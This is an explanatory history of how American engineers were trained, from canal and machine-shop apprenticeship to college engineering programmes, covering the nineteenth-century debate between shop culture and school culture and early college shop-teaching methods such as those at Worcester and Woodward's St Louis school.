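# The shift in engineering education from shop apprenticeship to engineering science, and the return of design

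## How did Americans become engineers before college was the normal route?

For most of the nineteenth century, Americans learned engineering on the job from working engineers. Colleges then took over, at first with workshops of their own, and after 1945 they rebuilt their courses around mathematics and "engineering science". Since the 1960s, critics have partly brought back design and hands-on work. Each change came out of a disagreement about what an engineer needs to know and whether a classroom can teach it. People who train researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend) now face the same question, and they have no settled science to teach.

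Six terms come up throughout this history:

- Apprenticeship is learning a trade or profession by working under practitioners on real jobs. A boy who spends four years in a locomotive works, filing parts beside a paid machinist, is an apprentice.
- Engineering science is the study of scientific principles as they bear on engineering problems. Fluid mechanics, for example, lets an engineer work out how much pressure water loses on its way through a long pipe.
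- Analysis means calculating how a given structure, machine or process will behave: how far this beam will sag under that load.
- Design means deciding what to build, with incomplete data and competing demands. An engineer who must choose between a bridge and a ferry, on a fixed budget and a guess about future traffic, is designing.
- Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in skilled action but cannot fully put into words. A machinist may hear that a cutting tool has gone dull and be unable to say what changed in the sound.
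- Engineering judgment is the ability to decide well where rules and calculations do not settle the matter. An engineer whose figures pass a foundation, but who distrusts the soil and orders another test pit, is using it.

### Learning on the canal

No American school offered a course of study in engineering in 1800, as Seely wrote in *European Contributions to American Engineering Education* (1999). Even in 1816 the country averaged only two engineers per state, and nearly all had given themselves the title, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of American Engineering*.

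The Middlesex Canal, a 27-mile waterway in Massachusetts, suffered from the shortage of engineers. Its engineer in the 1790s, Loammi Baldwin, was a cabinetmaker and surveyor. The canal bed leaked, nobody on the job knew how to build a lock, and the survey of one six-mile stretch was 41 feet off level. The company turned to William Weston, an Englishman who had no formal schooling but had worked on British canals. In eight weeks, Weston showed Baldwin how to seal the bed with clay and use better surveying instruments. Baldwin went on to a solid career and took in students of his own. Seely reports that they paid him $200 a year for instruction and that he paid them for their work.

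The Erie Canal, which runs 363 miles from the Hudson River to Lake Erie, was a far larger project. New York's canal commissioners offered Weston $7,000 to direct it, and when he declined they appointed four local men. Three were judges who had learned surveying to settle property cases, and the fourth was a schoolteacher. None of them had ever seen a canal, according to *Engineering The Erie Canal*, a history of the project in the magazine *Invention & Technology*.

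They first had to learn levelling, the measurement of height. The surveyor sets up a telescope with its line of sight exactly horizontal. An assistant, the rodman, stands a graduated rod on a point behind the instrument and then on a point ahead, and the difference between the two readings is the rise or fall of the ground. The party moves forward, repeats the step and adds up the differences, so small errors add up too. A canal allows only very small errors. On the fifty miles between Buffalo and Lockport, for example, the channel drops one inch per mile. The new engineers taught themselves levelling within a year. In 1818 two of them, James Geddes and Benjamin Wright, ran levels from Rome to Syracuse by different routes, closing a loop of a hundred miles, and their results differed by less than two inches.

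John B. Jervis also learned engineering on the canal. According to a short biography by the American Society of Civil Engineers, he had left school at 15 because his family could not afford more. He joined the canal in 1817 as an axeman, clearing trees from the line. The next year he was a rodman under the resident engineer, David Bates, a minister and amateur mathematician. Jervis had picked up some levelling while felling trees and had read two books on it, and he ended up teaching Bates how to measure elevations.

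By 1819 Jervis, at 23, was a resident engineer himself. He surveyed, estimated costs, drew maps and managed contractors on a section that was 17 miles long according to Seely and about seven according to ASCE. In the winters he read mathematics, mechanics, hydraulics, carpentry and mill-wrighting. By 1823 he was supervising 50 miles of open canal. He moved on to another canal and then to railroads, and in 1836 he became chief engineer of the Croton Aqueduct, which brought water to New York City from a dam 41 miles north of Manhattan. He designed the dam, the masonry channel, the bridges, the tunnels and the reservoirs. The aqueduct opened in 1842 and served the city for more than a century.

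Technical expertise on the Erie Canal depended little on rank. A carpenter named Cady drew up the plan for the wooden troughs that carried the canal over streams, and the engineers used it for nearly all of them. Canvass White, an assistant engineer, spent a winter in England at his own expense studying canals and waterproof cement, then worked out how to make the cement from local rock. Historians have often called the Erie America's first school of engineering, and Invention & Technology claims that virtually every important American engineer before 1850 trained there or under someone who had.

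That is strong evidence that people could learn to build large works by building them, but weaker evidence that the method worked in general. Jervis was the most successful example, and most of the men who worked as axemen in 1817 did not become chief engineers. The Middlesex Canal had relied on the same kind of learning, with poor results. The Erie also leaked and flooded, and when the state surveyed it for enlargement from 1836, surveyors including Jervis found problems along every section.

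Jervis saw that learning in the field had left gaps in his colleagues' knowledge. In 1830 he wrote to James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College, that even the country's leading engineers suffered from "a great deficiency in scientific knowledge". He complained that men passed for engineers without asking why their methods worked or whether those methods would apply elsewhere. An engineer who knows only that a wall held on one river has little basis for designing one on another. Jervis still treated practical experience, not schooling, as the main way to learn. He kept bringing young men up through the ranks on his own projects, preferring country boys used to living outdoors.

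### Inside the machine shop

Mechanical engineers, who build engines and machines, learned their trade in the shop. An apprentice gave the owner some years of cheap labour in return for free access to the shop. He filed and fitted parts, tended lathes, helped at the forge and the foundry and, if he was lucky, spent time at the drawing board. He also learned a good deal that nobody set out to teach him, such as which castings came out sound, how the foreman divided up a job and what customers sent back.

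*On the Origin and Development of American Mechanical "Know-How"*, by the historian Ferguson, quotes a visitor's account from 1800 of Nicholas Roosevelt's shop in New Jersey, which was boring a large steam-engine cylinder for the Philadelphia waterworks. A cutter driven by a water wheel was taking about three quarters of an inch off the inside of the iron casting. One man spent nearly all his time inside the cylinder with a hammer, another minded the moving frame, and a third ground the cutting tools, which went dull after ten minutes and took another ten to change. The crew had worked day and night for three months and expected to need six more weeks. They stopped for dinner but didn't consider this time lost, because the metal would otherwise have overheated. A boy on that crew could learn to tell when a tool had stopped cutting or the metal was getting too hot, which he couldn't have looked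 up in any handbook.

George Escol Sellers, Ferguson's main source, never served a formal shop apprenticeship, so Seely's claim that every mechanical engineer of the time went through one is slightly too strong. Sellers was born in Philadelphia in 1808 to a family that made papermaking equipment and fire engines. He grew up in and out of the city's workshops and took a drawing class from a machinist. Another of his teachers was Henri Mogeme, a German craftsman who came to the family's works looking for a job. Mogeme built a small brass foundry there and taught the boy casting and brazing, always starting from the beginning. At 24, Sellers inspected leading machine works in England and found some of their tools too light for their work.

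He wrote all this down after he was 75, but Ferguson checked the reminiscences nearly line by line and found them reliable. Ferguson judged the Philadelphia mechanics "often short on principles" but credited them with "a highly developed intuitive sense of fitness". Jervis said something similar about the canal men, with the emphasis reversed.

Mechanical engineers kept learning on the job decades longer than civil engineers, who build canals, railways, bridges and waterworks. *The Development of Engineering Schools in the United States* (Joint Committee on Engineering Education, 1918) reports that it is difficult to find anyone with special school training among the many people who built America's locomotives, steam engines, machine tools and farm machinery between 1820 and 1870. The committee found a number of civil engineers from the same years who had studied at West Point or Rensselaer.

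Part of the reason is that civil and mechanical engineers needed to know different things at the start of their careers. Every civil engineer had to survey, which requires trigonometry, and any college with a mathematics teacher could teach that. Mechanical engineers needed first-hand knowledge of machine tools, which their profession considered a basic requirement and no college had the equipment to teach. Little of that knowledge was on paper. Ferguson found that shops built many machines from full-size chalk drawings or from no drawings at all, and in 1819 the *North American Review* warned that anyone who wanted engineering books would have to import them at great expense. Mechanical engineers' calculations were probably harder too, because a bridge or a dam mostly stands still while the parts of an engine move, heat up and wear.

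Shop men could also point to results. In 1852 a New York works cast and bored engine cylinders 14 feet across, and two years later a British government commission was in the United States buying machine tools for the armoury at Enfield. Owners and engineers who had trained in shops saw little reason to let professors train engineers instead. The historian Monte Calvert later called their outlook "shop culture" and contrasted it with the "school culture" of those who wanted engineers trained in colleges.

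### The first schools

The United States Military Academy at West Point, which opened in 1802, was the country's first engineering school. It was tiny until Sylvanus Thayer took charge in 1817. Thayer had just returned from Paris, where the army had sent him to study French military schools and where he and a fellow officer had bought more than a thousand French books. He modeled the academy on the École Polytechnique, which the revolutionary government had founded in 1794 on the idea that all technical work shares a common basis in mathematics and science.

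Thayer cut back drill, used only French textbooks and hired only the academy's own graduates to teach. But he put less emphasis on abstract science and more on problem solving than the French did, and he added easier courses for Americans who arrived badly prepared.

The academy mattered to civilian engineering because the General Survey Act let the President lend army engineers to canal and railway projects from 1824 to 1838. Many officers stayed in uniform just long enough to build a reputation, then resigned for private practice. Seely reports that although the academy's first purpose was to supply the army, 231 of the 940 men who graduated between 1802 and 1837, about a quarter, worked at some time as private civil engineers. He found no formal rivalry between academy graduates and apprentice-trained engineers, though he thinks the academy's education was especially useful for planning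 larger projects.

Rensselaer, in Troy, New York, began with a different aim. Stephen van Rensselaer, a great landowner, founded the school in 1824. Kmiec (2012), in *Displacement and Equilibrium*, points out that the founding letter refers to training teachers for the sons and daughters of farmers and mechanics, although people often say he meant the school for those children themselves. The first head instructor, Amos Eaton, had published a surveying manual for farmers' boys called *Art without Science*, and he had little patience with lectures and recitation. His students performed experiments in front of one another. They visited mills, farms and tanneries, then tested what they had seen in the laboratory, and they surveyed land for exercise.

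Rensselaer became an engineering school gradually. Lectures on civil engineering began in 1828, and in 1835 the school awarded its first degrees in the subject to four students, after a 40-week course. It did not drop its other programmes until around 1850, when it reorganised on French lines with a three-year engineering degree.

Many older colleges added some engineering to the classical curriculum, largely because they needed students. Seely calls the results "partial courses," meaning a few classes, usually in surveying and the mathematics behind it, that did not lead to a bachelor's degree. Washington College in Pennsylvania hired a West Point graduate to teach civil engineering as early as 1832, and Princeton and New York University had similar arrangements. Earlier historians overlooked most of these courses and counted at most half a dozen engineering schools before 1850. *The Education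 of Engineers in America before the Morrill Act of 1862* (Reynolds, 1992) concludes that many engineers thought to be self-taught or apprentice-trained may have had some college instruction, which makes it harder to separate shop training from schooling. Nobody has established how many did.

The large expansion in college engineering followed the Morrill Act of 1862. According to a history from WPI, a Massachusetts engineering college, Congress gave each state 30,000 acres of federal land for each of its senators and representatives. The states were to sell the land to support colleges that taught agriculture and the "mechanic arts", the period's term for engineering and the skilled trades. Standards varied widely. Texas A&M took students with a ninth-grade education and taught them carpentry and blacksmithing without any theory. Engineering soon drew more students than agriculture at several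 of these "land-grant" colleges. By 1900, land-grant colleges enrolled 8,093 of the country's 11,904 engineering and architecture students, according to figures Seely reprints. Their share was highest, at about three quarters, in mechanical engineering, which had relied on shop training longer than any other branch.

The Joint Committee counted four engineering schools in 1860, 17 in 1870, 70 in 1872 and 85 in 1880. American schools had graduated only about 866 engineers by 1870 and added 2,259 over the next ten years, or roughly three per school per year. At many colleges in the 1870s, nine out of ten freshmen left before finishing.

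By 1900, Seely writes, the classroom had replaced apprenticeship as the normal way into engineering. That was true of newcomers, but not of the profession as a whole. The profession then had 45,000 members, according to the National Academies, while the Joint Committee's figures give about 17,400 engineering graduates for the whole nineteenth century. Even if all those graduates were still practising, more than six in ten engineers had no engineering degree.

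## What did defenders of the shop and of the school disagree about?

Mechanical engineers argued for decades over moving their training into colleges. The best-known history of the argument is Monte Calvert's *The Mechanical Engineer in America, 1830–1910* (1967). *Low Cost, Mass Use* (Downey, 2007) summarises Calvert's account as a struggle among leading engineers. An elite of machine-shop owners and shop-trained engineers, who largely controlled the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) after its founding in 1880, opposed professors who wanted colleges to train engineers through mathematics, science and organised instruction. By 1902, Calvert wrote, an Illinois professor could say with some truth that proper engineering practice now required a technical education.

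The two sides disagreed about how people learn engineering. They also competed over who would enter the profession and what standing its members would have. Calvert's labels, "shop culture" and "school culture", cover both disputes, though they are separate.

### The case for the shop

Crane (1909), in *The Utility of All Kinds of Higher Schooling*, put the shop's case very bluntly. R. T. Crane was a Chicago manufacturer who had once designed steam-heating systems, and his argument runs roughly like this:

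1. Engineering knowledge comes from practice. Colleges only store information "gathered from the practical workers of the world".
2. People can pick up that knowledge on the job while earning wages, and they can look up any theory they need in a book.
3. A great engineer needs unusual brains, and no school can give anyone brains.
4. So a school that teaches everybody wastes most of its money. Crane put the cost of a technical education at $5,000 and guessed that one student in a thousand could become eminent, which comes to $5 million per eminent engineer. Even if one in ten benefited, each would have cost $50,000.

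Calvert's shop owners also argued that apprenticeship was the way to find unusually intelligent people. In Downey's phrase, they believed engineers were "born, not made". An owner who watched a boy on real jobs for several years could see whether he noticed a bad casting and what he did when an engine due on Friday would not run. Commercial pressure was part of the test, because a customer would return a bad machine whatever the excuse. Even the professors partly agreed. The Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey sent its final-year students around the leading machine shops to learn "what is meant by real business".

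Crane was more confident than his evidence justified. He listed great engineers who never went to a technical school, from the British canal and bridge builders to the men of the Erie Canal, but he didn't count the self-taught engineers who failed. He also exaggerated the stories, for example by doubling the distance that the Erie surveyors had levelled. When a man succeeded without school, Crane took that as proof that he hadn't needed it, but he didn't accept the success of men who had gone to school as evidence in its favour.

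The $5 million figure has a different problem, because it treats the education of the other 999 students as worthless. Crane himself thought only about 5% of engineering work called for the most highly trained engineers. The value of schooling for the other 95% depended on whether it made ordinary engineers better at ordinary jobs, and he had no measurements of that.

His argument about the consequences of failure was stronger. An apprentice who turned out to have no gift for design could still earn a living as a machinist, and the shop had benefited from his labour while he trained, whereas a student had spent years and a good deal of money to discover the same thing. But if nobody can give a man brains, a foreman can't either, and the more a shop works as a filter, the less the success of its famous graduates is evidence of good teaching.

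### The case for the school

The professors started from the claim that principles outlast particular machines. In the shell of a steam boiler, for example, the stress in the plate equals the steam pressure times the boiler's radius, divided by the plate's thickness. At a steam pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the stress in a quarter-inch plate is 9,600 pounds per square inch on a boiler four feet across and twice that on one eight feet across. An apprentice may learn that quarter-inch plate is good enough for the boilers his shop makes, but an engineer who can derive the formula also knows when that rule will fail.

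At the International Congress of Education in Chicago in 1893, Gaetano Lanza of MIT called an engineer who could not derive his own formulae "a dangerous man to be trusted with responsible work". He wanted courses in every branch of engineering to give the fundamental subjects priority over everything else. But he admitted that there had been little testing of full-sized pieces under conditions close to those of practice until about fifteen years earlier. Before that, an engineer with good formulae often had poor numbers to put into them, so shop men in the 1860s had some reason to distrust calculation.

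The professors also claimed that working life would not teach the principles by itself. Jervis had complained of this among canal engineers in 1830, and practising engineers were still complaining in 1876. That year Alexander Holley, president of the American Institute of Mining Engineers, gave an address titled *The Inadequate Union of Engineering Science and Art*. He praised the progress of metallurgy, including the cheap steels that works were now making by the million tons, but spoke of the "embarrassing incompleteness of the union between engineering science and art". He faulted both the profession and the craft. The mining and civil engineers met jointly to debate technical education, and the printed record, *Discussions on technical education*, fills 146 pages. A later presidential address to the mining engineers, *American Mining Schools*, credited these debates with bringing the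 subject before the country.

The third claim was that a school could build ability in large numbers of "average" students, while a shop could only reveal it in a few. This is Calvert's wording, and it makes the contrast sharper than the professors did. Robert Thurston, the leading advocate of the school, said in Scientific American's *Instruction In Mechanical Engineering Part 2* (1884) that the average man could do well in a school's shop course if he was "following his natural bent". But a man with no natural aptitude who entered such a school hoping to do creditable work would be making "a great mistake". Thurston and the shop owners therefore agreed that engineers needed some talent, but they disagreed about how many people had enough of it and how much good teaching could add.

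They also differed over who should judge what engineers needed to learn. At the Chicago congress a Professor Allen said that "an educator can far better gauge the requirements" of an engineer's education than an engineer can. He added that he had spent more of his own career as an engineer than as a teacher. Crane thought the opposite, and doubted that any engineering firm would pay most professors $2,000 a year. Neither man compared shop-trained and school-trained engineers of similar ability doing similar work, which would have been necessary to settle the question.

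Defenders of the shop and of the school disagreed less about the need for shop experience than Calvert's labels suggest. Thurston called the engineer "a designer of constructions, not a constructor", but he also thought nobody could direct machinists, founders and patternmakers without knowing the basics of their trades. He wanted students to learn a little of each trade at college, while the shop owners wanted them to learn one shop thoroughly and pick up theory as they needed it.

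### Robert Thurston's school

Thurston was born in Providence, Rhode Island, in 1839, the son of a partner in a company that built steam engines. According to ASME's *The Thurston Collection of Laboratory Artifacts at Cornell University* (2019), he built a working model of one of the company's engines in his father's shops in 1855, a year before he entered Brown University. He left Brown in 1859 with a certificate in engineering and began a traditional apprenticeship in the family firm. When the Civil War broke out, he joined the Navy as an engineering officer. Afterwards he taught at the Naval Academy, where he tested steam engines and lubricating oils.

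In 1871 he became professor of mechanical engineering at the newly founded Stevens Institute. That July he drew up a course, which he later printed in *Instruction In Mechanical Engineering Part 3*. Students began with the strength and cost of materials and went on to tools, with exercises in the workshop. They then studied the theory of machines, followed by windmills, water wheels and steam engines. By the end they were planning whole machine shops and foundries and estimating their cost. They also took higher mathematics, physics, chemistry, and modern languages and literatures.

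Stevens could not afford all of this. Taxes on its founding bequest and unexpected building costs had reduced the money available, and for several years there was almost no shop teaching. In 1875 Thurston opened a "mechanical laboratory" with loans from friends and himself. Businesses brought it technical problems and paid for the answers. Students learned to do research by helping, and Thurston planned to spend the income on the parts of the course that Stevens had neglected. Three years later he started the shop course by personally guaranteeing its staff's wages. He then fell ill, and the president of Stevens, Henry Morton, kept the course going with many thousands of dollars of his own money.

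The research from these years illustrates what the professors meant by principles. Steam-boiler explosions were killing several hundred people a year in the United States, and Thurston served on a national board that studied them. To test boiler metals, he invented a machine that twisted a sample and automatically recorded the load and the amount of twist. He used it to discover work hardening in 1873. Iron or steel springs back from a small load, but a load beyond its elastic limit changes its shape permanently. Thurston found that straining the metal past that limit raised the limit for later loads. A designer could use that fact in a bridge as well as a boiler.

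ASME elected Thurston its first president in 1880, when he was 41, and he served two terms. In 1885 he moved to Cornell to run Sibley College, its struggling school of mechanical engineering. He raised the entrance requirements, made the testing laboratory central to the course, took students on long tours of industrial plants and regularly invited well-known engineers to lecture. Between his arrival and his death in 1903, Sibley grew from about 60 students to nearly a thousand, and from seven faculty to 43. According to ASME, it was the largest and best-known mechanical engineering programme in the country. This growth shows that students wanted what Thurston offered, but not whether his graduates were better engineers than the apprentices of the same years.

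In 1893 Thurston set out his whole programme in a paper of nearly 200 pages for ASME's *Transactions*. He argued that the United States was falling behind Germany "in a race in which they have many years the start of us". Germany had a national system of technical schools that supported its industry. Thurston's colleagues elsewhere rejected two of his proposals.

The first was to leave the liberal arts out of engineering education, because Thurston considered them a distraction. He did not oppose culture itself, and one listener at the Chicago congress that summer understood him to want general culture first and technical training second, at least for the rich. Other colleges kept some liberal education inside the engineering degree, usually at its edges. According to Downey, they did so because engineers were going to manage people, so a purely technical education made little sense. The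 law may have mattered as much. The National Academies point out that the Morrill Act called for a "liberal and practical education" that included classical studies, and the land-grant colleges taught most of the country's engineering students.

The second proposal was for a national system of technical education, headed by a technical university in Washington, DC. According to Downey, the idea "never had a chance", because Americans believed that progress came from individual initiative and distrusted central direction. This explanation is plausible, but Downey infers it from the general attitudes of the period and quotes nobody who rejected the plan for that reason.

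### Who could become an engineer

A boy could enter a machine shop only if an owner took him, and his prospects depended on whether he got beyond the lathe to the drawing board. Downey says the system produced an "entrepreneurial elite of gentlemen in industry". An owner's son such as Thurston could expect to move up quickly. A boy without connections could rise too, but only if somebody noticed him.

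Congress had passed the Morrill Act partly to help the "industrial classes" move up in the world, and the land-grant colleges admitted many students whom no shop owner knew. But the time schooling took was also a barrier. Crane estimated that high school and college together took eight years and cost about $10,000, including the wages a boy gave up. A family that needed a fifteen-year-old's pay could afford an apprenticeship but not eight years of school. Thurston's higher entrance requirements at Cornell also favoured boys from good secondary schools.

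Many very rich families chose not to send their sons to technical schools. Ellen Henrotin, a Chicago clubwoman, told the International Congress of Education that people thought of these schools as suited only to "the middle classes". She knew several railroad men whose sons had shown a taste for technical work by the age of ten or twelve, but the parents insisted on a classical education.

Working people were divided over technical schools. *The Workshop and the Classroom* (1999), a history of industrial training in Philadelphia, mentions a bitter row in Cincinnati in 1886, after some leading manufacturers there opened one. Trade unionists thought it would train strikebreakers and cheapen labour. Other labour reformers answered that apprenticeship was dying anyway, so public schools ought to give working-class children another way to advance. Charles Ham, who campaigned for handicraft teaching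 in schools, made a similar attack on Thurston. In an essay that SciPer's *Manual Training* summarises, Ham warned that the European trade schools Thurston admired would perpetuate "a system of caste in education".

Neither the shop nor the school was open to most women or Black Americans. Machine shops took on boys. Georgia Tech, one of the new colleges, opened in 1888 but admitted no women until 1952 and no Black students until 1961.

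Some of the enthusiasm for science was more about status than learning. The National Academies found that engineering professors, whom their classical colleagues looked down on, made their courses more scientific after 1870 partly to win academic respect. Some naval engineers also hoped to gain respect through universities. Foley (2005), in *The Navy Roots of American Mechanical Engineering*, an unfinished draft, quotes Walter McFarland, a young officer who wanted the Navy to post him to Cornell as an instructor. He wrote in 1882 that such postings would let people see that naval engineers were "a body of educated gentlemen and not mere engine drivers". Crane, by contrast, resented the prestige of college men. If one of them had copied his heating systems, he complained, the world would have called the copyist a great engineer and left the steamfitter who designed them "without standing".

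These are complaints about status, and they can be fair or unfair without telling anyone whether thermodynamics helps a person design an engine.

### Why the schools won

One reason is that the shops stopped offering the training their defenders valued. William Sellers, a Philadelphia machine-tool maker and a relative of George Escol Sellers, told the city's Engineers' Club in 1890 that manufacturers had "so divided and subdivided" the crafts that few masters of a whole craft could still find occasion to practise it. He called apprenticeship "impracticable" for the huge workforce that now needed to learn only "the special details of an art".

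A boy in an old shop might follow an engine from the pattern to the finished machine, while a boy in a large works in 1890 might drill the same holes in the same part for a year. The boy in the large works would be useful almost at once, but he would see very little of how the parts fitted together or why the designer had chosen them. Sellers spoke as a leader of the manufacturers who had divided the work this way, so "impracticable" partly means that they no longer found all-round training worth paying for.

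Philadelphia's employers were already looking for a replacement for the old apprenticeship. In 1878 the Baldwin Locomotive Works joined with the Spring Garden Institute, a local school, to train its apprentices partly in a classroom. *The Workshop and the Classroom* treats this as the start of the system that replaced the old one. The scheme trained skilled workmen, not engineers, but the old shops had drawn both from the same group of boys, so the supply of shop-trained engineers shrank along with all-round apprenticeship.

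Demand for trained people was also growing faster than the old shops could meet. Downey links this to American industry's aim of selling goods cheaply to a mass public. Singer's annual output of sewing machines rose from 250,000 in 1874 to over 500,000 in 1880. Steelmakers turned out rails in enormous quantities, with less concern for quality than their European rivals. Companies like these needed many competent people to do calculations, prepare drawings and supervise production. The shops had been set up to pick out a few future owners and chief engineers, whereas the land-grant colleges had been set up to teach large numbers. Downey thinks this is why school training fitted the new industry and shop training did not.

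The country had about 40,000 engineers in 1900, by Downey's count, and 134,000 in 1920. That is a net gain of about 4,700 a year, in addition to replacements for engineers who died or retired. An apprenticeship system that relied on a few experienced engineers watching a few boys could not easily have grown that fast.

Demand is an incomplete explanation, however, because the Morrill Act came well before Singer's great expansion, and the new engineering schools produced very few graduates in the 1870s. Crane complained that professors founded engineering departments without asking whether anyone needed them, and for those early years his complaint was reasonable. In *The Growth of American Mining-Schools and their Relation to the Mining Industry* (1894), Christy dated the real development of mechanical engineering courses from about 1880. They overtook civil engineering in student numbers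 around 1890. Public money and ambitious professors seem to have established the schools before the large companies found them useful.

Manufacturers helped the schools by sending equipment. An 1879 law let the Navy lend up to 25 officers a year to colleges as engineering instructors. One of them, Mortimer Cooley, went to the University of Michigan in 1881 and wrote to companies across the country asking for equipment. The makers of the Westinghouse air brake sent him a complete set worth $500, and William Sellers's company sent a locomotive injector, which forces water into a boiler. By 1887 the Detroit Wheel Company was asking Cooley to recommend a new superintendent with both a college education and practical experience, which suggests that this employer, at least, did not think it had to choose between them.

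### How well does Calvert's account hold up?

Thurston fits the division between shop and school badly. Downey, following Calvert, writes that Thurston was not a product of shop culture. In a Korean study, *The Advent of the 19th Century American Mechanical Engineers*, Lee (2011) argues that he was, and that the "old boy network" of shop families was essential to much of what he achieved as an engineer and educator. Thurston's early life favours Lee's view. He grew up around an engine works, built an engine there as a teenager and served an apprenticeship there. Unlike most apprentices, he had already been to college.

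Lee's wider argument is harder to accept in full. Lee limits "mechanical engineers" to those who inherited the social standing of the leading machinists, a line that runs from wealthy families such as the Stevenses through the mid-century machine-tool makers. Crane, a steamfitter who hated the colleges, would hardly count under this definition. With so narrow a group, it isn't surprising that Lee finds cooperation where Calvert saw conflict.

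Thurston's views were also not quite those that Calvert assigns to the school side. Downey thinks Thurston wanted technical education to produce a new cultural elite, on something like the German model. Although Thurston did the most to build up the country's largest mechanical engineering school, he was not wholly comfortable with mass education, and he grumbled to a friend that Cornell's founders had plainly intended "to make it useful to the masses".

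Navy engineers belonged to neither of Calvert's groups. Annapolis taught them science and mathematics and gave them practice in running real engines, and the 1879 law then sent them to various colleges. A speaker quoted in Marine Review in 1899 said that a large proportion of the country's leading mechanical engineers had been naval engineers in the Civil War, including ASME's first two presidents. Foley calls Navy engineers the foundation of ASME. A history from Georgia Tech says ASME aimed to replace shop culture with professional education, while Calvert says the shop elite largely controlled the society. All three descriptions of ASME could be partly true, since its first president had been an apprentice, a naval officer and a professor.

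The most serious objection is that Calvert's book says little about engineers who were not leaders. Sinclair (1986), in *Local History and National Culture*, lists it among the histories that mainly describe the profession's central figures and their organisations. Sinclair estimates that 75% to 80% of engineers in the main branches never joined their national society. Historians know very little about how these engineers trained, or whether they cared about the argument between the shop and the school.

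Sinclair suggested looking at local engineering clubs instead, and found a comic play that the Engineers' Club of St. Louis put on in 1930. Its hero is a new graduate who boasts, "I know how every beam of concrete bends!" The first company he approaches turns him away because it wants experienced men for low pay. One play is weak evidence, and this one was staged twenty years after Calvert's period ends, but the engineers who wrote it were evidently still joking about what a degree leaves out, long after the colleges had won.

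## How did colleges try to teach what the shop had taught?

After colleges took over the training of engineers, they still had to give students some experience of making things. Laboratories such as Thurston's provided part of it. Between 1868 and 1918, colleges and companies also tried four other arrangements, which differed in how close they brought students to real production.

| Arrangement | What the student did | Who corrected the work | Did a customer have to accept it? |
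|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial shop at Worcester, Massachusetts | Made machine parts beside paid machinists | Foremen who also taught | Yes |
| "Russian system" at MIT and in St Louis | Made practice pieces, one tool at a time | A teacher | No |
| Cooperative course at Cincinnati | Alternated between paid jobs and classes | Foremen at work, professors at college | Yes |
| Company courses, such as General Electric's | Moved between jobs after graduating | Foremen | Yes |

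The fullest comparison is in *A Study of Engineering Education* (1918) by Charles Mann, a University of Chicago professor who carried out the inquiry for the Joint Committee on Engineering Education. Mann drew mainly on visits to 20 schools. He admired the Cincinnati course and distrusted practice pieces, so it helps to check his opinions against his own figures.

### A factory on campus

Worcester Polytechnic Institute started in 1868 with money from Ichabod Washburn for a small factory on campus. The factory employed at least 20 skilled machinists and sold its products on the open market. Students worked beside the machinists on a graded series of parts that the business needed.

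Production and instruction conflict in a shop like this. If a customer orders fifty identical spindles, a student learns a lot from making the first and very little from making the fiftieth, but the shop still has to make all fifty. Worcester therefore had its paid machinists do much of the repetitive work.

Charles Thompson, who had organised the Worcester shops, argued for selling what students made. He did so in *The Modern Polytechnic School* (1883), his inaugural address as first president of Rose Polytechnic Institute in Indiana. In Mann's summary, Thompson wanted students to feel responsible for valuable materials and to know that they were making something another person wanted. He thought shopwork was liable to drift towards the purely abstract side of mechanics if nobody had to buy the product.

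Educators from Maine, New Jersey and Virginia came to see the Worcester shops. But the shops did not cover their costs, and the committee in charge spent much of its time trying to cut those costs to what the institute could afford. A college that copied Worcester had to pay a crew of machinists as well as a faculty. Of the other schools that Mann visited, only Illinois and Pennsylvania State treated making saleable products as an essential part of shopwork.

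Students at Illinois also made a product, a two-cylinder petrol engine, but without machinists. They built it in more than 300 standard operations, each with an instruction sheet and a time limit, and took turns as workmen, foremen, storekeepers and inspectors. The college posted weekly grades based on how each student's time compared with the standard, and class sections competed as teams. The students and their friends readily bought the engines. Mann objected that a student's main task was now to follow directions intelligently. That seems fair, although many factory jobs in 1918 were much the same.

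### Practice pieces

In 1876 John Runkle, the president of MIT, saw an exhibit from the Moscow Imperial Technical School at the Centennial Exposition, a world's fair in Philadelphia. The school had broken construction down into typical operations, such as filing, turning, boring and forging, and grouped them by the tools they required. A beginner practised each operation without trying to make anything useful. Runkle called this "a fundamental and complete solution" to the problem of teaching engineers practical mechanics. Schenck's *Manual Training Schools in America* (1995) dates MIT's decision to set up shops for this kind of teaching to 17 August that year, and according to Mann the shopwork began in 1877.

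Calvin Woodward developed the method furthest, at the Manual Training School in St Louis, which took boys of about fourteen. In wood-turning, a lathe spins a block of wood while the boy holds a cutting tool against it. Woodward's course had 19 exercises, which ran roughly as follows:

1. The boy takes a block two inches square and eight inches long and uses a carpenter's gouge to turn it into a plain cylinder.
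2. He cuts cylinders that meet cones, using a smaller gouge.
3. He takes up the wide chisel and cuts a cylinder in steps with square shoulders.
4. He moves on to curves, which bulge outwards at first and later reverse direction, and he makes a small baluster.
5. He screws a block to a flat plate and cuts across the grain. To reach the back of the piece, he first has to make a wooden holder, or chuck, that grips it.
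6. He turns a ring, a sphere and a goblet, and finishes with a piece of his own design.

Each step added a tool or a difficulty, and a finished piece could often serve as the raw material for the next. One teacher could supervise 24 boys at 24 lathes.

Woodward also told the boys how he would mark their work. For one piece of joinery he gave 30 points out of 100 for laying out the cuts, 20 for squaring the wood to size, 15 each for sawing and chiselling, and 10 each for clean surfaces and speed. The boys first marked their own work by comparing it with the teacher's. An apprentice in a busy shop might wait years for such a clear explanation of what was wrong with his work.

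Some of the skill still could not be put into words. Woodward gave two rules for the gouge: cut the wood instead of scraping it, and work from the thicker part towards the thinner. He admitted he could not describe the full use of even this one tool, and said boys would learn some of its advantages only by trying it.

A boy who spoiled a cylinder lost marks and some cheap wood, and no customer was waiting for the piece. Woodward defended this, arguing that a school whose main aim was to make useful articles would turn into a factory, and that the boys would have plenty of time to make things after they left.

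The Americans had adopted only half of Moscow's method, judging from *The Russian System*, a visitor's account from the 1880s. Moscow students spent 1,344 hours on separate exercises in their first three years, then 1,008 hours over the next three among a hundred workmen who were making machinery for sale. The school's sales were about 60,000 rubles a year in 1881 and 1882, compared with total annual spending of 250,000 rubles. The exercises kept beginners away from expensive work until they were less likely to ruin it. The visitor's one complaint was that each squad of younger boys had to spend a fixed number of sessions in each room, no matter how fast it learned.

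Runkle knew that his version left out production, and he expected graduates to complete their practical education in manufacturing works. It was much cheaper, because it needed only simple tools and enough teachers to run the classes. By 1918 most American technical schools used it, and Mann thought the low cost had made it more attractive when money was scarce. MIT had organised the work so well that about 300 hours gave a young mechanic skill in the basic operations of his trade.

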